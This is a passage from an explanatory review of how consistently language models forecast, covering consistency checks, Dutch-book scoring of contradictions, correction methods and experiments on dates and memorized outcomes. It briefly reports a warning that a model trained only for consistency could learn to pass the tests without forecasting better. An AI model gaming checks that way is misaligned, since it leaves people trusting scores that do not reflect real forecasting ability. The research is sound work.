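An older experiment tested whether forecasts move in the right direction as the year in the question changes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 1,220 versions of 380 forecasting questions. They ran four checks, scored each violation from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

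| What the answers must satisfy | Questions | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings get the same probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years do not move the wrong way | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

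Bayes' rule requires that the chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A. Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over four percentage points counts as a strong violation. The threshold for an event and its opposite is 20 points, so the rates in the Bayes' rule row are not directly comparable with the others.

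The check on later years comes closest to testing timing. Fluri and colleagues asked, for example, how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, a number that can't fall over time. Similarly, the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower. Fluri and colleagues compared the order of the five forecasts with the order of the years using Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, and scored the violation as (1 − ρ)/2. A sequence in the correct order scores 0, a fully reversed one scores 1, and a random order scores 0.5 on average.

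This threshold is lenient. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives a score of 0.05, and swapping the first with the third gives exactly 0.2, which still doesn't count as strong. GPT-4's forecasts were therefore badly out of order on the 8 of 50 questions where it had strong violations, as were GPT-3.5-turbo's on 21. Randomness is unlikely to explain most of these violations. Fluri and colleagues took the median of several runs, and when they repeated identical questions in the rewording check, chance accounted for less than a fifth of that check's strong violations.

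Every version of the Everest question names a year and asks for a number of climbers. Fluri and colleagues did not ask the counterpart of a fixed-probability question, which would be "By what year will 10,000 people have climbed Everest?" A model could pass their check with steadily rising numbers and then answer this reverse question with a year that doesn't fit those numbers. The forecasts are also single best guesses without probabilities.

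To improve consistency, they told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the results on Bayes' rule did not improve. This suggests that good results on one check don't carry over to others, so a model whose probabilities for opposites always add up to 100% could still give conflicting answers about timing.

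Both models are now long out of date, but more recent ones still give inconsistent forecasts. In 2026, Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts of stock returns were incoherent, to degrees that varied across 15 models. Their results don't include a comparison of the two timing formats either.

### Questions that ask for a date

Some forecasting benchmarks contain both yes/no questions and questions whose answer is a date. In *SocietyBench* (2026), for example, models estimate whether an event falls within a given window of time in some questions and name the calendar date of an event in others. *SocietyBench* scores the two kinds of answer on separate scales, so a model's results on one can't be subtracted from its results on the other.

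A benchmark can score a predicted date by its distance in days, d, from the true date. To stop a few enormous errors from dominating the average, it can convert the distance with a formula such as 2/(1 + e^(−αd)) − 1, where α controls how fast the penalty grows. With α at 0.01, an error of 100 days scores 0.46, and an error of 1,000 days or more scores almost exactly 1. The result runs from 0 to 1, like a Brier score, but it measures the error in a date rather than in a probability.

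A more basic problem with asking "When will it happen?" without naming a probability is that the question is ambiguous. In the earlier example of an event with a constant 5% yearly chance, the most likely single year is the next one, because the event can only happen in a later year if it hasn't happened already. The median wait is 13.5 years and the average is 19.5. A forecaster could defend any of these as the best date, but only the median should match the year that gets a 50% answer to a fixed-year question. As with a fixed-probability question, the wording also tends to imply that the event will happen.

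### Errors about the current date

A question about timing is hard to answer without the right starting year, and models don't represent the current year in a single way. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the year directly and also tested which verb tense they predicted for different years. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after "In 2060 there", it should predict "will". The first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely is the present year implied by the model's choice of tense.

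In models trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the instruction-training data. But when the instructions to one small model named a different current year, it repeated that year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years and changed its verb tenses to match for only 1.7%. The most successful of the other models, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, did both for about half of the target years.

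A wrong starting year would not by itself create a gap between formats. Suppose it is the start of 2026 and a model correctly uses the 5% yearly chance but counts from the start of 2023. Its median would be mid-2036 instead of mid-2039, and its probability of the event before 2040 would be 58% instead of 51%. The median would be too early and the probability too high, but the two answers would still be consistent with each other.

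A model's answers to the two formats could conflict if it uses a different starting year for each. It might count 13.5 years forward from 2023 when asked for the median, but count from the 2026 date in its instructions when asked for the probability by a named year. It would then give mid-2036 as the median but only a 42% chance that the event happens by then. This is only a possibility, because no experiment has shown that the year implied by a model's grammar affects its forecasts. Stating the current date in both prompts is an easy precaution, though it may not remove the error completely.

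Changing the stated date can also change forecasts that ought to stay the same. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models recent figures for growth, inflation and interest rates, and told them to ignore anything they knew about the world after a cutoff date. They then asked the models to forecast an economic figure, such as the interest rate, a year ahead. In one test, the researchers kept the figures and the cutoff the same but moved "today" from a real past date to one well beyond the model's release. A model that obeyed the instruction should have produced the same range of forecasts for both dates, but none of the tested models did.

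The likely explanation is that the models memorized the outcomes. One prompt was dated May 2005, with a cutoff in 2002 and an interest rate of 3.0%. The model Kimi-K2 explained at length why the rate might reach 5.0% by May 2006, supposedly from what was known in 2002. The actual rate on that date was 5.0%. Because a single correct forecast proves little, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts across dates.

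Their models answered with an economic figure rather than a probability or a year, so the results don't test the two formats. But they show a risk in testing the formats on past events. A question that names 2006 may prompt a model to recall what happened in 2006, while a question that asks "by what year?" gives it no such cue. The model's answers would then differ between formats because of memory.

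### Would a model share the human gap?

Models learn from human writing, which includes many forecasts, and may repeat the patterns in those forecasts. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasts or something similar. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are probably not independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written.

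Kauk used one wording that named no year, so the study can't show a gap between formats. If models echo human forecasts, they may answer fixed-probability questions with early dates and fixed-year questions with low probabilities, as people do. But echoing could also remove the gap, because press reports about the researcher survey usually give a single combined result, such as "researchers see a 50% chance by 2047", which answers both kinds of question.

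A model might also take hints from the years listed in the question and judge by a few remembered cases, which would make the year it gives for a 90% probability too early. These two habits could explain the gap in people's forecasts.

On the other hand, if a model starts from one yearly chance, it can calculate the answers to both kinds of question, and they must agree. The same is true of a growth rate. Suppose a machine must become 16 times faster before it can do some job, and the model's median estimate is that the machine's speed doubles every two years. Four doublings take eight years, so the median date is eight years away, and the probability that the machine can do the job by then is 50%. Models that reason before answering can do sums like these easily.

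This works only if the model chooses the same yearly rate in both conversations, and the question format may affect that choice. At a 5% yearly chance the median wait is 13.5 years, and at 4% it is 17. A change of one percentage point in a rate that the model largely guessed would move the date by three and a half years, even if its arithmetic were correct.

There is also some reason to doubt that reasoning leads models to replace familiar figures with calculations. Kauk queried the models at every level of reasoning effort they offered, and more effort barely changed their estimates of extinction risk. It mainly raised the upper end of their range, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium. But extinction from AI has no obvious base rate, so the models had little to calculate from.

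A reasonable guess is that the gap will be small for events with good statistics, such as deaths from a common cancer, and larger for events without them, such as the arrival of human-level AI, but nobody has tested this.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would ask the same model both kinds of question about the same events, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other. Both prompts would define the event in identical words, state the same current date, supply the same evidence and require the same amount of explanation. The comparison would use the model's uncorrected answers.

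The fixed-year question needs several versions to test whether the choice of years affects the forecast. One version could list only 2040, a second could list 2030, 2040 and 2050, and a third could list 2040, 2070 and 2100. The probability for 2040 should be the same in all three. If it is lower when the list includes 2100, the model is probably treating the list as information about the event.

The fixed-probability question should be asked both with and without a "never" option, to show how much of any gap comes from assuming that the event will happen. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an expert survey in which respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000, or ticked a box marked "never", for each of 10%, 50% and 90%. The instructions for the fixed-year question also need care. Dreksler and colleagues told their fixed-year respondents that 0% means an event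 will certainly never occur, which may have reminded them of a possibility that the fixed-probability respondents could not express.

Each version should be run several times, and Kauk's data give a rough guide to how many. Stable differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variation in single answers, and differences between runs accounted for the rest. Averaging five runs raised the stable share to 85%, and the standard formula for such averages implies about 92% for ten. Repeating the questions is practical, as Kauk started all 3,330 queries on one day. The model should then be asked one more fixed-year question, in a new conversation, to check that it gives a 50% probability of the event happening by its typical median year.

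Testing many events matters more than repeating each question many times. If the gap varies across events with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the average gap would be about four points with 100 unrelated events and more than twelve with ten.

To find out which format is more accurate, the experiment also needs events whose outcomes were settled after the model's training ended. Betting markets could supply many. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) describes how Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, often lists one question with many deadlines. It listed 63 deadlines in 2026 for the question of when the United States would strike Iran. Each deadline gives a question like the fixed-year one but over a shorter period, and the date of the strike settles all of them. They still count as one event in the analysis, since a single surprise affects every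 deadline.

The prices for that question also show how much the possibility of "never" can matter. On 21 February, a week before the strike, traders put the chance at 20% by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by 31 December. A straight line between the first two figures reaches 50% around 22 March. Someone who assumed that a strike was certain by the end of the year would instead use the date when the line reaches half of 75%, around 13 March. That assumption makes the median nine days earlier, even though the question was only weeks from being settled.

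One way to score both formats on the same scale is to turn each set of answers into a curve and calculate the Brier score at the same deadlines. Suppose a model gives an event a 20% chance within three months, 50% within six and 60% within nine. When asked for times instead, it answers two months for a 10% chance, four for 50% and ten for 90%. Straight lines between these last three points give the probabilities in the right-hand column.

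| Deadline | Stated probability | Probability implied by the stated times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 30% |
| 6 months | 50% | 63% |
| 9 months | 60% | 83% |

If the event happens in the fifth month, the stated times have a better average Brier score (0.084) than the stated probabilities (0.150). If it does not happen within nine months, the probabilities score better, with 0.217 against 0.395 for the times. A test that included only events that eventually happened would therefore favour whichever format gives earlier dates. Researchers have to choose the sample before anyone knows the outcomes, or at least without regard to them.

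### A worked example

Suppose a model gives an event a 35% chance of happening by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2060. The model then gives 2042 when asked, in another conversation, for the year by which the chance reaches 50%.

The fixed-year answers rise by 25 percentage points in 20 years, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the probability rises from 35% in 2040 to 50% in 2052, so the implied median is ten years later than the fixed-probability answer of 2042. For 2042, the same rate gives a probability of 37.5%, which is 12.5 points below the 50% in the fixed-probability answer.

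The straight line is an assumption, but a different smooth curve would give similar results. For example, if an event that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening in each year between 2040 and 2060, the median is about 2051 and the probability by 2042 is 38%.

The three answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the probability could jump to 50% in 2041, perhaps because of a scheduled decision, and then rise slowly to 60%. To rule this out, the experimenter would ask for the chance by 2042 in a new conversation. An answer of 38% would mean the model had given two incompatible probabilities for the same event and date.

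Whether the gap could be chance depends partly on the number of runs. Suppose the model's probabilities vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points, and both probabilities in a run tend to be high or low together. If the probability rises by 1.25 points a year, the implied median has a standard deviation of about four years. If the stated median years vary by the same amount, the difference between one answer in each format has a standard deviation of 5.7 years, and a ten-year gap is not very surprising. With ten runs in each format, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.8 years, and a ten-year gap would be more than five standard deviations from zero.

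If the gap remains after these checks, the fixed-probability question may be leading the model to assume that the event will happen. Suppose the model, when asked, gives a 25% chance that the event will never happen. If it then assumes that the event will happen, it will answer with the year by which the chance reaches half of the remaining 75%, or 37.5%. The straight line reaches 37.5% in 2042, so the assumption would explain the whole ten-year gap, and telling the model that the event may never happen should move its answer to about 2052. If the answer stays at 2042, the listed years may be the cause. Replacing 2040 and 2060 with 2035 and 2045 would show whether the model's fixed-year curve shifts with the listed years.

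## Do models contradict themselves on logically related questions?

Nobody has measured the gap between the two timing formats, but researchers have measured many other contradictions in models' forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025) reports the broadest test, which used ten rules compared with Fluri and colleagues' four. All its questions ask for the probability of an event, and none asks for a year. But a model that can't keep its probabilities consistent across separate conversations will probably also struggle to keep its dates consistent with its probabilities.

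### From one question to several

Paleka and colleagues needed questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended but early enough for the forecasts to be scored. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites, and had language models write another 2,621 based on news articles from July and August 2024. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to nearly all of these questions would have been yes. To balance them, the researchers had GPT-4o write variants about other companies or countries. For example, a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about Ford in the United States.

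GPT-4o then turned these base questions into sets of related ones. Negating or rewording a question requires only that question, but other rules need two or three base questions, and random combinations can be absurd. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. They had a model rate 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each rule.

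A further step rejected sets with faulty logic. According to its instructions, "half the world's population lives in Asia" does not imply "Asia has at least 3 billion residents", because the number of residents also depends on the size of the world's population. But an epidemic of more than 15 cases per 100,000 people does imply one of more than 10.

At least two of the published example questions still have conflicting deadlines. One asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed terms allow a landing until the end of 2030. Another asks about a Russian Moon mission before 2030 but lists 31 December 2030 as its resolution date. If a model follows one deadline in the original question and the other in a rewording, it can give two different probabilities without contradicting itself. Nobody has counted such errors, so the failure rates below may be somewhat too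 high.

The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Some set-ups required only a number, and others had the model write out its reasoning first. The models answered every question in a set separately, and most of them answered 500 sets for each rule.

### The ten rules

In the table, A, B and C are events, and P(A) is the probability that the model gives to A.

| Rule | What the answers must satisfy |
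|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no more than P(A) or P(B), and no less than P(A) + P(B) − 100% |
| Or | P(A or B) is no less than P(A) or P(B), and no more than their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
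| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) |

One of the questions asks whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. A model that answers 5% should give a 95% chance that Switzerland won't hold one (negation). It should also answer 5% when asked whether the Swiss will vote on EU membership in a national referendum by the end of 2027, provided the detailed terms match (paraphrase). A referendum before 2028 is also a referendum before 2030, so the answer for 2030 must be at least 5% (consequence). The consequence rule covers fixed-year questions with different deadlines, although most of the pairs that test it need not involve dates.

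Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that the United States passes a certain AI law before 2028, and a 50% chance that Canada adopts a national AI policy by then if the American law passes. To follow the conditional rule, the model must give a 20% chance that both happen.

### Pricing a contradiction

Paleka and colleagues compare violations of different rules using a single unit, the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book (a set of bets against the forecaster that makes money whatever happens). Under Fluri and colleagues' earlier negation score, answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation are exactly as bad as answers of 89% and 1%, since both sums miss 100% by ten points.

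If a bookmaker's fixed prices contradicted each other even slightly, a bettor could win an unlimited amount by repeating the same bets forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a bookmaker who moves the price with every trade (a logarithmic market maker). A trader who moves the price of a claim from x to y earns ln(y/x) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − y)/(1 − x)) dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

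Let a be the model's probability for a claim and b its probability for the opposite. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is

if the claim is true: ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b))

if the claim is false: ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b).

A higher p raises the first total and lowers the second. The trader can count only on the smaller of the two, which is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

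p² / (a(1 − b)) = (1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b).

Taking square roots and solving for p gives

p = √(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Putting this p back into either total gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If the answers are consistent, b equals 1 − a, the two square roots become a and 1 − a, and the profit is zero.

| Claim | Opposite | Sum | Guaranteed profit V |
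|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 101% | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 60% | 110% | 0.010 |
| 50% | 70% | 120% | 0.043 |
| 2% | 94% | 96% | 0.011 |
| 89% | 1% | 90% | 0.057 |

Answers of 89% for a claim and 1% for its negation are penalized more than five times as heavily as answers of 50% and 60%. Both pairs are inconsistent by 10 points, but the first implies that the chance of the claim being false is both 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference, while the second implies 50% and 60%. For rare disasters the ratio often matters more than the difference in points, so a measure that is stricter near 0% and 100% seems sensible.

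Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if V is at least 0.01, or about one cent. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement. They chose this one to match the inconsistency of a forecaster who gives the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

The same formula applies to two wordings of one question, with the second probability in place of 1 − b. It could also score conflicts between timing formats. Suppose a model gives 2042 as its median year for an event, which implies a 50% chance that it happens by then, but answers 38% when asked for that chance directly. V is 0.015, so this would count as a failure.

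Paleka and colleagues used a second measure, which treats the forecaster as if it estimated probabilities from 400 simulations. It counts a mismatch as a failure if it is too large to be a plausible sampling error. The two measures have nearly the same threshold for probabilities around 50%.

### How often the models failed

The full results for each rule include o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and GPT-4o-mini, which gave its forecasts without writing out any reasoning. Both are from 2024, so the rates below don't describe current models.

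| Rule | o1-mini, website questions | o1-mini, news questions | GPT-4o-mini, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 27% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 13% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 38% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 75% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 27% |

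o1-mini's failures were often large. Its average V for negation on the website questions was 0.07, as much as if it had given 50% to an event and 75% to the opposite.

These rates aren't comparable with the much lower rate Fluri and colleagues found for GPT-4 on negation, because their threshold was a 20-point gap. The threshold here is about ten points near the middle of the scale and less towards the ends.

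The rates for different rules aren't directly comparable either. Two wordings can disagree in either direction, while the consequence rule fails only if the first event gets the higher probability. If the two events were about equally likely, random errors alone would make the consequence rate half the paraphrase rate. So although o1-mini failed the consequence rule about half as often as the paraphrase rule, it didn't necessarily understand implications better than rewordings.

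GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself less than o1-mini on the simplest rules and more on the conditional and chained conditional rules. Perhaps o1-mini's reasoning varied each time, making its answers less stable, but still helped it multiply probabilities correctly. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit the results for the expected evidence rule, which o1-mini failed more often even though that rule also requires multiplication. Paleka and colleagues left estimating how much each model's answers vary at random to later work, so the paraphrase failures could come from the new wording or from chance.

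*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which is the expected evidence rule under another name, and separates contradictions from variation between rewordings. After subtracting that variation, two of the models were consistent to within about two percentage points on average. Three had contradictions that persisted across rewordings and differed from item to item. Models that reasoned for longer were no more coherent. These results are better than those from 2024, but three of the four types of problem were artificial, with exact answers, and real forecasts are less clear-cut.

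Negation seems to cause difficulties beyond ordinary sensitivity to wording. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma simulated people's opinions and gave probabilities for a statement being true and for it being false. For every model, these two probabilities conflicted more than the probabilities for two wordings of the same question. But when the models had evidence, most pairs were perfectly consistent, including 215 of Qwen's 288, so the conflicts came from a minority of pairs. The word "not" doesn't fully explain the conflicts. Explicit negation made them larger for Qwen and Llama but smaller for Gemma, and they also appeared between alternatives that were both worded positively.

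### Do contradictions predict inaccurate forecasts?

If more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate, researchers could use consistency to judge a forecast for 2060 today. Paleka and colleagues measured each forecasting set-up's inconsistency and compared it with the set-up's Brier score. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the more inconsistent set-ups were also less accurate, and a negative correlation means the more inconsistent set-ups were more accurate.

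| Rule | Profit measure, website questions | Profit measure, news questions | Simulation measure, website questions | Simulation measure, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
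| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional rules have strong correlations in every column. Negation, the most familiar test of coherence, has a strong correlation on the website questions but not on the news questions. The correlation for the expected evidence rule goes from 0.20 to 0.77 on the same forecasts when only the measure changes.

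These correlations are also imprecise. The charts have 14 set-ups for the website questions and 12 for the news questions. If the set-ups were independent, a correlation of 0.49 across 12 of them would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, and the true value behind a correlation of −0.36 could easily be zero or slightly positive. The 0.92 for the conditional rule would have a narrower interval, from about 0.76 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is larger because several set-ups used the same model with different prompts.

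Paleka and colleagues warn that their sample of forecasters is small and may not represent future ones. They also point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the two would correlate even if consistency had no separate connection with accuracy. They correlated the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models. The correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, only a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all the rules combined under the profit measure. The combined score may therefore largely reflect how capable the underlying model is.

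A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, but it satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules perfectly. It fails the conditional rule because it gives 50% for both events together, when the rule requires 25% (50% times 50%). V is then 0.069, seven times the threshold. This may partly explain why the conditional rule tracks accuracy better than negation does.

The outcomes in this study were also only months away. Paleka and colleagues hypothesise that the relationship extends to longer horizons, but they can't test that with their data.

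### Betting a model's forecasts against each other

The final prices left by the trader who profits from a contradiction are consistent, so they can serve as a corrected forecast. Paleka and colleagues used this idea to build ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates a related one, gets the model's probability for each, and finds the prices that maximise the trader's guaranteed profit. It then returns the corrected probability for the original question. For example, if the model gives 70% and 40% for two wordings of the same question, the corrected probability is 55.5%.

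Correcting each answer once doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The system corrects the first answer to about 55% by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 65% by comparing it with the third. The two corrected answers still differ by ten points.

Applying the system to its own output helps, but the number of model calls grows quickly. One round with all ten rules takes 49 calls per question, and four nested rounds take 49⁴, or nearly six million. Paleka and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini, so they tested only a few rules.

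The table has their results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions, with and without four rounds of correction.

| Result | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation failures | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase failures | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Expected evidence failures | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| Conditional failures | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
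| Average V, all rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced failures of the rule it targeted, but the negation correction made the model more inconsistent overall and less accurate. Failures of the "and" rule, which the table leaves out, rose from 20% to 65%. Correcting for both negation and paraphrase nearly eliminated failures of those two rules, but the Brier score was 0.202, again worse than with no correction.

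A correction can make forecasts worse because the formula has no information about which answer is wrong. Suppose a model sensibly gives an event 20% but misjudges the opposite and gives it 60%. The formula raises the event's probability to 29%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score for that question worsens from 0.04 to 0.08. Opposites of complicated questions may be especially hard to judge, which could explain the damage to the "and" rule.

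The other two corrections improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and the expected evidence correction lowered the average V by over 40%. Paleka and colleagues don't regard these gains as reliable. The gains might also come mostly from averaging rather than from making the forecasts logically consistent. Both corrections combine several forecasts, and averaging reduces random error even when all the forecasts answer the same question, as Alur and colleagues found with repeated runs. A fair comparison would use the same number of model calls to repeat the original question and average the answers.

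Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained only to be consistent could learn to pass the tests without forecasting any better. But *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on facts rose when its training included a penalty for exploitable probabilities.

### The questions for 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published a set of 900 questions about events up to the start of 2028, from which they built 300 tests of each rule. One question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three years in a row. GPT-4o, using written reasoning, failed 49% of the negation tests, 37% of the paraphrase tests, 7% of the consequence tests and 66% of the conditional tests.

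Few results exist for newer models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The training lowered V by 15% overall. The average fell from 0.010 to 0.003 for the consequence rule and from 0.030 to 0.020 for paraphrases, but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 for negation. GPT-4o averaged 0.033 for negation, so the trained model was about twice as inconsistent on that rule.

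No one seems to have published results for a current frontier model on this set as of early December 2026. The evidence on such models comes from other tests, including Andrews and Sarkar's test on stock returns.

Anyone who runs the set now should check which events have already happened. One published example of the expected evidence rule uses questions about the space industry's revenue if the Democrats win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterm elections and if they don't. A model with access to the result no longer has to weigh the two cases, so the test is easier. In 2028, researchers will also be able to use the outcomes to test whether the contradictions in GPT-4o's answers from 2024 predicted which of its long-range forecasts were wrong.

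### Patterns that resemble people's

Some of the contradictions are systematic. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) took 24 pairs of events and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 for separate probabilities for each event and for combinations of the two. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold". The rest were about politics and society, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU.

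Zhu and Griffiths then combined these probabilities in sums that should always equal zero. One is the and-or rule from above, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). Another is P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B). With people's estimates, the first sum, which adds two probabilities and subtracts two, averages close to zero. The second adds two but subtracts only one, and it comes out too high. The error is about twice as large in sums with two more additions than subtractions. All four models showed the same pattern.

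A pull towards 50% would produce it. Zhu and Griffiths favour a theory called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and then moderates the result with a prior belief of strength β. If θ is the person's underlying probability, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. For example, underlying probabilities of 40% for rain, 30% for cold and 10% for both are coherent, and they imply 20% for cold without rain and 60% for rain or cold.

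| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 40% | 42% |
| Cold | 30% | 34% |
| Rain and cold | 10% | 18% |
| Cold but no rain | 20% | 26% |
| Rain or cold | 60% | 58% |

The and-or sum is 42 + 34 − 18 − 58 = 0, because the extra ten points in each answer cancel out. The other sum is 42 + 26 − 58 = 10, because it adds two answers and subtracts only one, which leaves ten extra points.

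The models' repeated answers also varied in the way people's do. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times, the answers varied most for probabilities near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. Larger models had smaller errors and less variation, but no model was fully coherent.

The resemblance doesn't prove that models and people make these errors for the same reason. A forecaster who always answers 50% would produce the same pattern of errors in the sums, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge. A rival theory, in which people misread some of the imagined cases at random, also predicts the same general patterns. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can be described mathematically as a form of Bayesian inference. That description relies on an assumption that may not hold for individual tokens, and they present the link as a conjecture.

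A pull towards 50% would also explain only some of the failures in Paleka and colleagues' tests. It would not cause negation failures, since answers of 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 add up to 1. The frequent negation failures must have another cause, such as random variation or a misreading of the opposite question. But the pull can cause failures of the conditional rule. If A has a 20% chance, and B has a 20% chance given A, the chance of both is 4%. The same pull turns these into 26%, 26% and 13.2%, while 26% of 26% is only 6.8%. V is then 0.012, which counts as a failure. So a model that is too cautious, as Alur and colleagues found models tend to be, would be less accurate and more likely to fail the conditional rule.

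### Contradictions when new evidence arrives

Forecasters also have to change their probabilities as they learn more. Bayes' rule determines the new probability from the old one and from how much more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A model can therefore contradict itself by giving these inputs and then a new probability that doesn't follow from them.

Larger models seem to follow Bayes' rule more closely when they update. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.906 between the logarithm of a model's size and how closely its updates follow the rule. But larger and newer models still update inaccurately when they answer without reasoning first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models from several families and release years all did so in a game of twenty questions, and their errors led them to choose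 worse questions.

A model that follows Bayes' rule may still not give the best forecasts. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting a model to take evidence into account and measured how far each departed from Bayes' rule. Some followed it almost exactly, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities going into the calculation must be wrong.

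Suppose a model gives an event a 10% chance and then reads a news report. It separately estimates that such a report is four times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't. By Bayes' rule, these two answers imply a 31% chance, but the model contradicts them by giving 45% when asked directly for its new forecast. If such reports are really nine times as likely when the event will happen, the correct answer is 50%, so replacing 45% with 31% would remove the contradiction but make the forecast worse. Chen and colleagues suggest using the size of the contradiction as a diagnostic instead, which in this case would lead a researcher to check the model's estimate of how much likelier the report is if the event will happen.

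## Does it matter whether questions are asked separately or together?

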